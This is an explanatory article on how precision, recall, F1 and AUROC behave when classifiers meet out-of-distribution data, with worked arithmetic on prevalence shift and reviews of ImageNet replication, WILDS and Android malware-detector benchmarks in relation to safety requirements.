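# Precision, Recall and Safety Requirements on Out-of-Distribution Data

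## What precision and recall measure, and how new data changes them

A binary classifier, such as a tumour detector, spam filter or collision warning system, is a program that sorts cases into positives, which have some property of interest, and negatives, which lack it. Developers usually judge a classifier by its precision and recall on labelled test data. Precision (positive predictive value) is the share of the classifier's positive outputs that are correct. Recall (sensitivity, or true positive rate) is the share of real positives that it finds. Both depend on the data as well as the classifier, although people tend to quote them as if they were fixed properties of the classifier.

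Test data normally come from the same source and conditions as the training data, and are called in-distribution data. In use, a system also receives out-of-distribution (OOD) data, whose statistical properties differ from those of the training data, such as images from another scanner, patients in another season, or roads in another country. This change in the data is called a distribution shift. It matters most when the system has a safety requirement, which is a stated limit on behaviour whose violation can cause or contribute to harm. Someone then has to set a degradation limit, the largest loss of performance that is acceptable before action is due. Whether precision or recall is a suitable measure for that limit depends on how each responds to a shift, much of which can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

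### Four outcomes and the metrics built on them

Most classifiers first give each case a score and then compare it with a decision threshold, the score above which the output is positive. At any one threshold a case can end in four ways. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through an example with 1,000 cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
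| Really positive | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Really negative | 90 (false positives, or false alarms) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Recall is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate, the share of real positives that the classifier fails to find, is one minus recall, or 0.20. The false positive rate, the share of real negatives that it wrongly flags, is 90 out of 900, or 0.10. (Medical studies more often report specificity, which is one minus the false positive rate.) Precision is 80 out of 170, or 0.47. Prevalence, the share of real positives among all cases, is 10%.

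Recall and the false positive rate each use only one row of the table, so doubling the number of negatives, with the same mix of easy and hard ones, would change neither. Precision uses a column, which includes both positives and negatives, so it depends on how many negatives happened to be in the test set.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. It equals twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the misses. Here it is 0.59. F1 ignores true negatives and gives a miss the same weight as a false alarm, which is hard to defend when a miss can injure someone. Accuracy, the share of all cases that the classifier gets right, is even worse for rare events. Baygin and colleagues show that at 1% prevalence, a rule that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.99.

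Unlike the preceding measures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold, and the area beneath it equals the probability that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative. Random guessing gives a value of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

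Calibration, a separate property, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.7, about 70% turn out positive. Baygin and colleagues made three versions of one set of scores: one calibrated, one with the probabilities moved towards the middle and one with them moved towards the extremes. All three had an AUROC of 0.825, but the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency was about 0.01 for the calibrated version and about 0.1 for the other two.

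### Precision follows prevalence

Let p be the prevalence, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Of all cases, a share rp are true positives, because a share p are positive and the classifier finds r of those. A share f(1 − p) are false positives by the same reasoning. Precision is the true positives over everything flagged:

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

A classifier with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.01 looks excellent. As an example, we can apply it to 100,000 cases at three different prevalences.

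| Prevalence | True positives | Misses | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1% | 900 | 100 | 990 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 10 | 999 | 8% |

The classifier is the same in every row. The number of false alarms barely changes, since nearly all the cases are negative anyway, but the number of real positives falls sharply. The formula is easier to reason with as odds. The odds that a flagged case is real equal r/f times p/(1 − p), the odds that any case is real. If r/f is 90, a flagged case is as likely to be false as true when prevalence is 1 in 91, or roughly 1.1%. A test set that developers balanced half and half has a far higher prevalence, 50%. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one classifier at one threshold whose precision is 94.4% at a prevalence of 50% and 47.2% at 5%.

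This is textbook material, but it is rarely measured on real data because doing so requires knowing whether each flagged case is real. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, ran a detector on stock-index futures prices to find the sudden moves that follow economic announcements, then used official release dates to check which detections were real. They tested it on three pools of candidate dates. On the US Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, where every date had an announcement, precision was 100%. On first Fridays, 82% of which had a jobs report, it was 91%. On a wider range of business days, about 10% of which had an inflation release, it was 18.3%. Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5% for the third pool, while the formula gives 17.7% using that pool's own prevalence and recall.

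The detector's false positive rate, f, was about 0.36, which is very high. Testing on the Federal Reserve calendar could not reveal this because the calendar contained no negatives. Huang and colleagues conclude that validation at high prevalence provides almost no evidence about performance at low prevalence. That conclusion rests on one detector and one market, but the algebra behind it is general. High precision on a test set rich in positives barely constrains f, which largely determines precision when positives are rare.

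### Three kinds of shift

Prevalence is not the only thing that can change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists three kinds of shift that dominate the literature: changes in the inputs x (covariate shift), in prevalence (prior probability shift), and in the relation between x and the true label y (concept shift). The paper also lists "label shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" as other names for a change in prevalence.

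Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of a positive, given any particular input, stays the same. In medical imaging, *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) attributes it to differences in scanners, acquisition protocols and patient populations. At a fixed threshold, precision and recall can each rise or fall, depending on where the new inputs fall. If more of them lie in a region where the classifier was always weak, both will probably drop. Even a classifier with exactly the right probabilities everywhere would have a different recall on a set with more ambiguous cases. Real classifiers are approximations, most reliable where training data were plentiful, and *Shift Happens* (2021) notes that covariate shift can make any classifier underperform unless it is Bayes-optimal, meaning as good as any rule could be. The old test results don't show whether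 precision and recall will rise or fall on the new data, or by how much. Finding out requires labeling new cases, or at least estimating the classifier's performance on them from other evidence.

The effects of prevalence shift are easier to predict. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) gives the example of a classifier trained when a disease was rare and then used during an outbreak. If the sick and the healthy each look the same as before, recall and the false positive rate at a fixed threshold stay the same, while precision rises according to the formula and falls again when the outbreak ends. The classifier does not stay calibrated, however, because a score of 0.3 that matched a 30% frequency before the outbreak understates the risk during it. González and colleagues point out that calibration is relative to a sample, so one classifier generally cannot be well calibrated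 for two samples with different prevalence.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effects of prevalence shift on 30 public medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task, then subsampled the test images until the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error grew as the prevalence moved further from its development value. F1 differed by as much as 0.46 between development and deployment data, while AUROC remained stable. Thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best ones. Recalibrating with an estimate of the new prevalence, and no new labels, corrected most of these problems and cut the average cost of the decisions by 25%. Few researchers seem to do this, since only one of 53 published works that used the same datasets mentioned recalibration.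 *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, still reported that common workflows handle prevalence shift insufficiently.

Concept shift is the hardest of the three to notice. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives an example from chest X-rays. Certain hazy patches that radiologists might have labelled as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 might afterwards count as signs of COVID-19. A bacterial pneumonia detector that still flags these patches would then produce false positives where it once produced true positives, so its precision would fall. Recall may hold or drop, depending on which cases keep the old label. Monitoring only the inputs would not detect pure concept shift, because the inputs do not change.

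### When recall survives a change of prevalence

The arithmetic assumes that recall (r) and the false positive rate (f) stay fixed when prevalence (p) changes. Recall stays fixed only if the make-up of the positives does not change, and the false positive rate requires the same of the negatives.

Fawcett and Flach (2005) argue, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, that whether true and false positive rates stay constant when class proportions change depends on whether the class causes the features or the features cause the class. They were responding to Geoff Webb and Kai Ming Ting's objection that the rates will seldom stay constant, which would undermine much of the case for ROC curves. In a factory that coats fluorescent tubes, ageing heaters produce more defective tubes, but each defect looks the same as before. The class causes the features, so the rates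 stay constant. When a model predicts whether someone will play golf from the weather and the person's free time, the features cause the class. If golf becomes more common, it is because the weather or people's free time changed, so the mix of inputs within each class has probably changed too, which can change the rates.

Fawcett and Flach noted an exception to their own rule. In phone fraud, the class does cause the features, but fraudsters come in several types with different habits. If fraud rises because one type multiplies, overall recall will move towards the classifier's recall on that type. For example, suppose a classifier finds 95% of severe cases and 70% of mild ones. With four severe cases to each mild one, recall is 0.90. If the ratio is reversed, recall falls to 0.75, although the classifier treats each case as before.

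In medicine, this is called the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) argues that it is close to unavoidable. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuum, such as blood glucose above a certain level, and tests err most often near the cut-off. A population with less disease tends to have a larger share of its cases just above the cut-off. So a test that specialists developed on hospital patients will typically have lower recall, but also a lower false positive rate, when it is used for screening in general practice.

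Their hypothetical example shows how large the error can be when this is ignored. A test for bacterial infection shows 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity in a study that compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic. A family doctor who uses the correct formula with a local prevalence of 10%, but takes r and f from the study, would compute a precision of 78%. In the general population, however, the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%, so the true precision is 50%. The futures detector of Huang and colleagues had a milder version of the same problem. By their counts, it caught 90% of the Federal Reserve's announcements but only about two thirds of the inflation releases, so their prediction needed a separate recall for each pool.

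Correcting for prevalence is worthwhile, but it doesn't account for other changes in the data. Applying a recall figure to a new setting requires some evidence that the positives there are of the same kind as those used to measure it.

### How precision can rise while misses multiply

So far precision has fallen for reasons unrelated to the classifier. It is more dangerous when the classifier misses more positives and precision doesn't fall. In 10,000 cases at 10% prevalence, there are 1,000 positives and 9,000 negatives. With a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.010, the classifier produces 900 true positives, 90 false alarms and 100 misses, so precision is 900/990, or 90.9%. If the data then shift so that recall falls to 0.60 and the false positive rate to 0.006, it produces 600 true positives, 54 false alarms and 400 misses. Precision rises slightly to 600/654, or 91.7%, even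 though the misses have quadrupled.

In the odds form of the formula, precision at a given prevalence depends on recall and the false positive rate only through their ratio, r/f. That ratio rose from 90 to 100, which explains the effect. Any shift that makes the classifier less likely to flag both positives and negatives can lower the two rates together in this way. Dimmer images could do this, as could a change of wording that lowers a text classifier's scores.

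A team monitoring a deployed system would have trouble noticing this drop in recall. Its members usually review the alerts and learn which were false, so they can easily track precision. But nobody checks the cases where the system raised no alert, and those include the misses. A degradation limit on precision alone would not have caught this shift, because precision rose slightly.

F1 would have shown the problem, dropping from 0.90 to 0.73. But F1 also drops when positives become rarer, even if the classifier works as well as before. In a calculation by Baygin and colleagues that held recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, F1 fell from 0.842 at a prevalence of 50% to 0.016 at 0.1%. An alarm on F1 could therefore mean that the classifier is missing more positives or only that the month had few of them. The miss rate, measured on enough labelled positives, can distinguish the two cases.

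### Fixed thresholds and threshold-free metrics

AUROC does not depend on prevalence or on the choice of threshold, which is often an advantage when comparing two models during development. But a deployed system acts at one threshold, and its users are affected by how it performs there.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any transformation that keeps the order leaves it unchanged, as Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) point out in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*. For example, if a classifier's scores run from 0 to 1 and every score is halved, the AUROC stays the same, but no case scores above 0.5, so recall at a threshold of 0.5 is zero. Shifts in the distribution of scores are less extreme in practice, but Roberts and colleagues consider them quite common between datasets from different sources. The threshold that best balances sensitivity and specificity can then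 be very different in the two datasets. When it is, a good AUROC on the test data overstates how well the model will work in use, because a clinic has to fix the threshold before using the model.

The proposed remedy is to report how much sensitivity and specificity change between two datasets at the same threshold, averaged over all thresholds. This improves on AUROC, but a safety requirement depends on the change at the threshold in use, and the average can still understate a large change there.

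AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so it does not give a classifier's precision or recall at any particular one, or show whether its predicted probabilities are accurate. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) tested an ensemble of networks, without retraining, on 614 images from an outside dataset. AUROC was 0.787. At a threshold of 0.50, the system found 82.2% of the malignant nodules but also flagged 43% of the benign ones, and its precision was 54.5%. Its predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by 0.19 on average.

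AUROC also does not show when false alarms far outnumber correct detections. Baygin and colleagues kept the scores of each class the same and lowered the prevalence from 50% to 1%. AUROC stayed at 0.866, while average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

The rule for choosing a threshold also matters. In another scenario, Baygin and colleagues picked thresholds on one set of data and applied them to 2,000 new cases at 10% prevalence. The threshold with the best F1 gave 44 misses and 67 false alarms, while one chosen to keep recall at 0.95 or above gave 10 misses and 348 false alarms. If each miss counts as twenty false alarms, the threshold with the best F1 is the worst of the five they tried, with the equivalent of 473.5 false alarms per 1,000 cases against 274 for the high-recall threshold. With other weights the order would change.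 Different users of one model can therefore have good reasons to choose different thresholds, as hospitals do with sepsis alerts, and a recall figure is incomplete without its threshold.

### From a ratio to a rate of harm

A safety requirement concerns how often harm occurs per unit of exposure, such as an hour of operation, a patient's day in hospital or an encounter with another aircraft. Precision and recall are not measured per unit of exposure. Recall is the share of real positives that a model detects, however many there are, and precision is the share of its alerts that are correct.

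*Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* (Bentley, Catanzaro and Ganiats, 2012) examines two tests for latent tuberculosis with published sensitivities (recall) of 81% and 88%. Among 10,000 people, the test with lower recall misses 19 infections at a prevalence of 1%, while the test with higher recall misses 120 at a prevalence of 10%. Recall ranks the tests correctly, but the number of infected people who go untreated also depends heavily on prevalence.

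To get from recall to harm takes at least two more numbers. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 0.90 watches for a dangerous event that occurs once in 1,000 hours. It misses one every 10,000 hours on average. If one miss in twenty injures somebody, that is an injury every 200,000 hours. At a site where the event occurs once in 10 hours, the same monitor with the same recall allows an injury every 2,000 hours. Written out for misses:

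harm per hour = real positives per hour × miss rate × share of misses that end in harm

False alarms add a second term of the same form, made up of the negatives per hour, the false positive rate and the share of false alarms that end in harm. A false alarm can cause harm by triggering an emergency stop in fast traffic, for example, or a needless operation. Precision appears in neither term, but it affects safety indirectly, through the people who have to respond to alerts. The 0.1% row of the earlier table had eleven false alerts for every real one. Staff who face that ratio may stop responding, and a correct alert that they ignore does no more good than a miss.

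New data can change every factor in the product. A different site may have more events, positives that are harder to find, and less time to recover from a miss. Recall measured on the old test set gives one of these factors, and only for the old population at one threshold.

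## Benchmarks that measure the drop: new images, new places, later dates

The most direct way to learn how a classifier performs on a new population is to collect labelled data from it and measure again. Researchers have done this with several benchmarks, the shared datasets used to compare models. The three experiments below tested classifiers on newly collected images of the same kind, photographs from unfamiliar places, and software from later years. Performance fell in all three, but researchers summarised the drop in different ways, and the choice of summary can change which of two models looks more robust.

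### ImageNet and CIFAR-10, collected a second time

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10 is a smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes. For almost ten years, researchers had compared image classifiers on the same test images from each. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as possible. For ImageNet, they built a set of 10,000 images from Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, giving crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk nearly the same task as before. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection behind the original, and two of the researchers labelled them instead of paid students. They then ran existing models on the new images.

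Every model did worse. On ImageNet, top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's first choice is right) fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, with the best model dropping from 82.9% to 72.2%. The best top-5 accuracy, which counts a correct label anywhere in the first five guesses, fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points. The ranking of the models barely changed on either dataset.

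Recht and colleagues considered several explanations for the drop. It was too large to be chance, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends only about two points either way. The newest models lost the least accuracy, although overfitting to the old test images should have hurt them most, since they came after years of tuning against those images. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one, and on ImageNet to about 1.1. The researchers acknowledge that this pattern does not exclude a constant amount of overfitting that affects every model equally. Neither retuning the models' settings nor training on part of the new test set explained the size of the drop.

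The remaining possible explanation for the drop was the images themselves. For each candidate image, at least ten workers had said whether it belonged to its class. Recht and colleagues used the share who said yes (the selection frequency) to build three versions of the new ImageNet test set.

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
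| To match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random among images at 0.7 or higher | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest of the three versions, even though all three came from the same pool and the researchers had checked the labels by hand. That gap is larger than the spread among all the convolutional networks they tested that were newer than AlexNet, the 2012 network that began the modern period of image recognition.

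The matching relied on noisy estimates, because each image's frequency came from only about ten workers. An image that only 60% of people would accept will sometimes score 80% by luck, so the matched test set can contain harder images than its frequencies suggest. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued that this bias accounts for most of the ImageNet drop, with about 3.6 of the 11.7 points remaining after correction.

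A change in how people select the test images can shift accuracy by more than many degradation limits allow. A team that sets a limit of, say, five points has to standardize how it collects and labels data first, or it will not know whether a breach comes from the system or from the new test set. In a small experiment on CIFAR-10, human accuracy was not significantly lower on the new images that were hardest for the models.

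### New cameras and neglected regions

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) brings together ten datasets in which the training and test data differ in ways that occur in practice, whereas Recht and colleagues tried to keep the data the same. One dataset consists of 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. The model has to identify which of 182 species appears in each photograph. It is trained on photographs from more than 200 of the traps and tested on photographs from others, with different lighting, angles, vegetation and mixtures of animals.

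The score is macro F1, the average of each species' F1 score, so rare species count as much as common ones. The model scored 47.0 out of 100 on new photographs from familiar cameras and 31.0 on photographs from unfamiliar cameras. Some of this 16-point gap could come from a different mix of species rather than worse recognition, because F1 varies with prevalence and a rare animal may live near only a few of the cameras.

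The size of any such gap depends on the baseline. Researchers usually compare the new score with the score on held-out data from the training sources, but data from a new place may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in overhead photographs. Where wheat grows more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model trained on local fields would do worse there. Measuring the drop against easier fields would then overstate the effect of the shift.

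The better comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes the training data. Ideally, a second model would train only on data from the new places, but most projects don't have enough labelled data for this. Koh and colleagues usually replaced part of the training set with data from the new places instead, then tested on the rest of the data from those places. For wheat, the model with some local training data scored 63.3% and the one without scored 49.6% on the same kind of fields, so the 13.7-point difference is due to the shift and not to harder fields. For the camera traps, they kept the simple comparison because they had divided the traps at random, so neither group should be harder on average.

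Some of the datasets use a worst-group score, which is the model's score on the group where it does worst. In one, the model identifies 62 kinds of building and land use in satellite images. It learns from images taken before 2013, and its score is its accuracy on images from 2016 or later in the worst of five world regions. A model whose training data included some later images scored 48.6%, while one trained only on earlier images scored 32.3%. An average over the regions would have been higher. In an example from the paper, accuracy was 55.3% in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa, which had far fewer images.

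A worst-group score can also exaggerate a shift. WILDS reports that a classifier of toxic online comments scores 92.2% in-distribution and 56.0% out-of-distribution, but the first figure is average accuracy and the second is a worst-group score. The worst-group score covers comments that mention any of eight identities, such as Muslim or female. It is the lowest of sixteen rates, two for each identity: the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags and the share of harmless ones that it leaves alone. The test comments come from the same platform as the training comments, only on different articles, so much of the 36-point gap already existed in-distribution, but the average didn't show it. The worst-group score is still valuable for a safety requirement, because it shows that for one identity the classifier got 44% of either the toxic or the harmless comments wrong.

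Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods meant to make models more robust. One, Group DRO, concentrates on the group with the highest loss. It raised the worst-group score for comments from 56.0% to 70.0%. On the camera traps, the best of the three methods gained less than two points over ordinary training, and the worst cut the score in half.

The performance drops in WILDS are not representative of typical shifts, because the researchers selected datasets with large drops. They left out several realistic shifts that reduced performance only slightly, including shifts between locations in object recognition for driving and between product categories in review classification.

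### Malware from later years

Malware detectors face constant shift because malware writers keep changing their software. Published detectors for Android apps nevertheless had F1 scores of up to 0.99. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued in *TESSERACT* that two common habits inflated such results.

One habit was to split the data at random. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers divide the data into ten parts and test on each part in turn after training on the other nine. If the apps span several years, the detector trains on apps that are newer than some of those it has to classify. Malware also comes in families of close variants, so a random split usually puts a relative of each malicious test app in the training set. In real use, the detector has to classify apps from families that did not exist when it was trained.

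The other habit was to test on a much higher proportion of malware than users encounter. Estimates of the share of malware among Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%, and Pendlebury and colleagues used 10%. They required every training app to be older than every test app. They also required the malicious and harmless apps in each test period to span the same dates, because otherwise a detector could tell them apart by the version of Android they were written for.

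Under these rules, they used a collection of 129,728 apps to train detectors on apps from 2014 and test them on each month of 2015 and 2016. Drebin, which uses features such as the permissions an app requests, had an F1 of 0.91 in cross-validation and 0.58 on later apps. The F1 of MaMaDroid, which models how an app's functions call one another, fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

To summarise a series of monthly results, Pendlebury and colleagues introduced area under time (AUT). If f(k) is the score in test period k and there are N periods, then

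AUT = [1/(N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)]/2, summed from k = 1 to N − 1

This is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores. For example, scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 give (0.7 + 0.5)/2, or 0.6. The formula works for any score between 0 and 1, so it can be applied separately to precision and recall, as in these results for two years without retraining.

| Detector | AUT of F1 | AUT of precision | AUT of recall | False alarms | Misses |
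|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 965 | 3,851 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 274 | 5,689 |
| Deep learning on Drebin's features | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 968 | 3,291 |

The detectors had almost the same precision, but their recall ranged from 0.20 to 0.53. MaMaDroid raised the fewest false alarms but missed the most malware. An analyst who checked only its alerts would think it was as good as the others.

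Pendlebury and colleagues also measured the effect of an unrealistic share of malware by removing harmless apps from the test set until 90% of the remaining apps were malicious. As expected, recall stayed the same and precision rose. A version of MaMaDroid trained on 90% malware had an F1 of 0.96 on this test set, against 0.30 on the realistic one. It had flagged many harmless apps, so removing harmless apps also removed false alarms. The version trained on 10% malware improved only from 0.32 to 0.33, because its recall was 0.20, and at that recall even perfect precision gives an F1 of 0.33.

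*TESSERACT* by Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended the earlier study to 259,230 apps and four years of testing, from 2015 to 2018. Cross-validation gave an F1 of 0.85 for Drebin and 0.84 for its deep-learning counterpart. Over the four years, the AUT of F1 was 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for the deep-learning version. The earlier paper had found that deep learning held up best over time in its tests, but Kan and colleagues report that this does not hold consistently. Deep learning did better in the second year, but the two methods were about equal over the whole period.

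The longer test also shows that recall began to decline early, while precision was stable for two years and then dropped. Drebin's AUT for precision was 0.85 over the first two years and 0.75 over all four, which implies roughly 0.65 for the last two. Its AUT for recall was 0.49 and 0.39 over the same periods, which implies about 0.29 for the last two. Drebin missed 3,716 malicious apps in the first two years, while its precision was stable.

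Tuning a detector for recall can keep its recall high for longer, but it causes more false alarms. When Kan and colleagues trained Drebin on a set with 95% malware, its AUT of recall rose to 0.91 over the first two years and 0.75 over all four. False alarms over the four years rose from 3,201 to 48,891, and the AUT of precision was 0.25.

More recent datasets extend the test to 2025. *LAMDA* (2025) compares four common kinds of detector. All did well on apps from the same period as their training data and much worse as the gap in time grew. The decline was uneven, with a sharp drop between 2016 and 2017. On another dataset, API Graph, F1 changed only modestly from year to year, so the rate of decline depends on the data as well as the detector. *McNdroid* (2026) trained detectors on apps from 2013. They did far worse on apps from 2018 to 2025 than on apps from 2014, but not always worse than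 on apps from 2016 and 2017, so extrapolating linearly from the loss after three years won't reliably predict the loss after ten.

### Summarising a loss in one number

These experiments use several summaries of the same basic event, a score that was higher on the old data than on the new.

| Summary | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | Old score minus new score | How good the model was at the start |
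| Ratio | New score divided by old score | How many points the model lost |
| Worst-group score | Lowest score among the chosen groups | The other groups, and any group that nobody defined |
| Area under time | Average score over the test periods | When the bad periods came, and how bad they were |
| Effective robustness | New score minus the score that other models' results would predict | Whether the new score is good enough |

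The absolute drop and the ratio of new to original accuracy can rank models differently for robustness. In the ImageNet experiment, AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a drop of 12.5 points that left it with 78% of its original accuracy. Fisher vectors, an older method, fell from 35.1% to 24.1%, a smaller drop of 11.0 points that left it with only 69%.

| Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Absolute drop | Ratio |
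|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points | 0.78 |
| Fisher vectors | 35.1% | 24.1% | 11.0 points | 0.69 |

Fisher vectors are more robust than AlexNet when measured by the absolute drop in accuracy, but less robust when measured by the share of original accuracy kept. A degradation limit of 12 points would reject AlexNet and accept Fisher vectors, while a rule that a model must keep three quarters of its original accuracy would do the reverse. Neither measure reflects that AlexNet is far more accurate on both sets of images. A limit on degradation therefore needs to be paired with a minimum score, or a poor model can pass because its original accuracy was too low to drop much.

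For safety, the ratio of error rates is often more informative than the ratio of accuracies, because harm tends to come from errors. Of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues list, the best had the smallest absolute drop in accuracy, from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The weakest model lost 12.5 points, but its error rate less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. The best model still makes far fewer errors, but an accident rate calculated from its old error rate would now be too low by a factor of nearly three.

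Area under time (AUT) almost ignores the order of scores. Monthly scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same AUT as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, although one detector is improving and the other is getting worse. AUT also averages over bad periods. Drebin's AUT of 0.50 over four years includes 0.75 in the first three months and 0.14 in the last three. Kan and colleagues recommend also calculating AUT over shorter windows to reveal such periods.

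### When old accuracy predicts new accuracy

Recht and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy on the new test set against its accuracy on the old one, and the points fell close to a straight line. For ImageNet the line was

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

and for CIFAR-10 the slope was 1.69 and the constant −72.7 points. A model with 75% on the old ImageNet images would get about 63% on the new ones.

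The fit was better still on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the curve below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 84% becomes about 1. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a line could arise. Suppose that every image has a difficulty, and that difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Suppose also that each classifier has a skill s, and that it gets an image of difficulty τ right with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Averaging over the images gives

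accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1))

On the probit scale, accuracy is then a linear function of skill for both test sets, each with its own μ and σ, so accuracy on one is a linear function of accuracy on the other. A harder test set has a higher μ, which lowers the line without changing the order of the models. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration and not the true explanation. It depends on the assumption that an image hard for one classifier is hard for all.

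In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues reported that the pattern is common. They found strong correlations for many models on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and on the satellite and camera-trap data from WILDS. The correlation was weaker for some artificial image corruptions and for a WILDS dataset of tissue samples from different hospitals.

Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below such a line. It matters because a model that is more accurate overall usually scores higher on shifted data too, and effective robustness removes that part of the gain. Recht and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist deliberate tampering with images and found it almost exactly on the line, so for this shift the training gave no benefit beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.

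Effective robustness depends on where the line is and on what scale it is fitted. The straight line for ImageNet predicts 18.8% for Fisher vectors, so their actual 24.1% appears to show an effective robustness of more than five points. A probit line through AlexNet and the best model predicts about 25%, which puts the same result slightly below expectation. Fisher vectors are much weaker than the networks that mostly determine the line, and at that distance the choice of scale determines whether they appear robust.

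### Where the line breaks

The malware results cast doubt on whether the line always holds. A developer therefore can't be confident that the most accurate model on ordinary test data will also be the best on shifted data. Drebin and its deep-learning counterpart were almost tied in cross-validation, so those scores could not have shown which would do better in a given year. The deep-learning version was ahead in the second year of testing (0.55 against 0.51) and behind in the third (0.35 against 0.39).

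Higher in-distribution accuracy can even go with lower accuracy after a shift. Suppose that one hospital's scanner leaves a faint mark on images from its cancer ward. Among models that differ mainly in how much they rely on the mark, those that do better on that hospital's data will do worse elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Damien Teney and colleagues showed that such inverse correlations occur in real data, and argued that earlier studies could have missed them because of the models they chose to compare. When this happens, developers who always keep the model with the best in-distribution score will discard the ones that do best after the shift.

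Progress on a benchmark may also not carry over to other datasets. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Fang and others that early improvements on ImageNet went along with better results on real-world datasets, but that this correlation disappears for network designs later than VGG (2014). Recht and colleagues used a second version of ImageNet rather than different datasets, so both results can be true. Models may keep the same ranking on a careful copy of the test set even if that ranking is a poor guide to how they perform on a more distant task.

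Robustness to one shift may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests language models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Most earlier work had judged generalisation with a single out-of-distribution test set. The paper instead compares scores on several such sets, after using regression to remove the part explained by in-domain performance. The remainder is close to effective robustness, since it measures how far a model scores above or below expectation. For OLMo2, the correlations between these remainders showed no clear trend, so doing better than expected on one shifted test set did not reliably predict doing so on another. WILDS cites a similar case for images, in which a method improved robustness on a standard dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite data.

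### How far a few shifts can support a safety requirement

Accuracy weights all errors equally. On ImageNet, confusing two breeds of dog lowers accuracy as much as failing to recognise a vehicle. Even with only two classes, accuracy can hide a dangerous change. If a model produces 100 misses and 400 false alarms on 10,000 cases, its accuracy is 95%. If a shift changes these to 400 misses and 100 false alarms, accuracy stays at 95% while misses quadruple. Of the three experiments, only the malware tests come close to providing the miss rate needed for a safety requirement.

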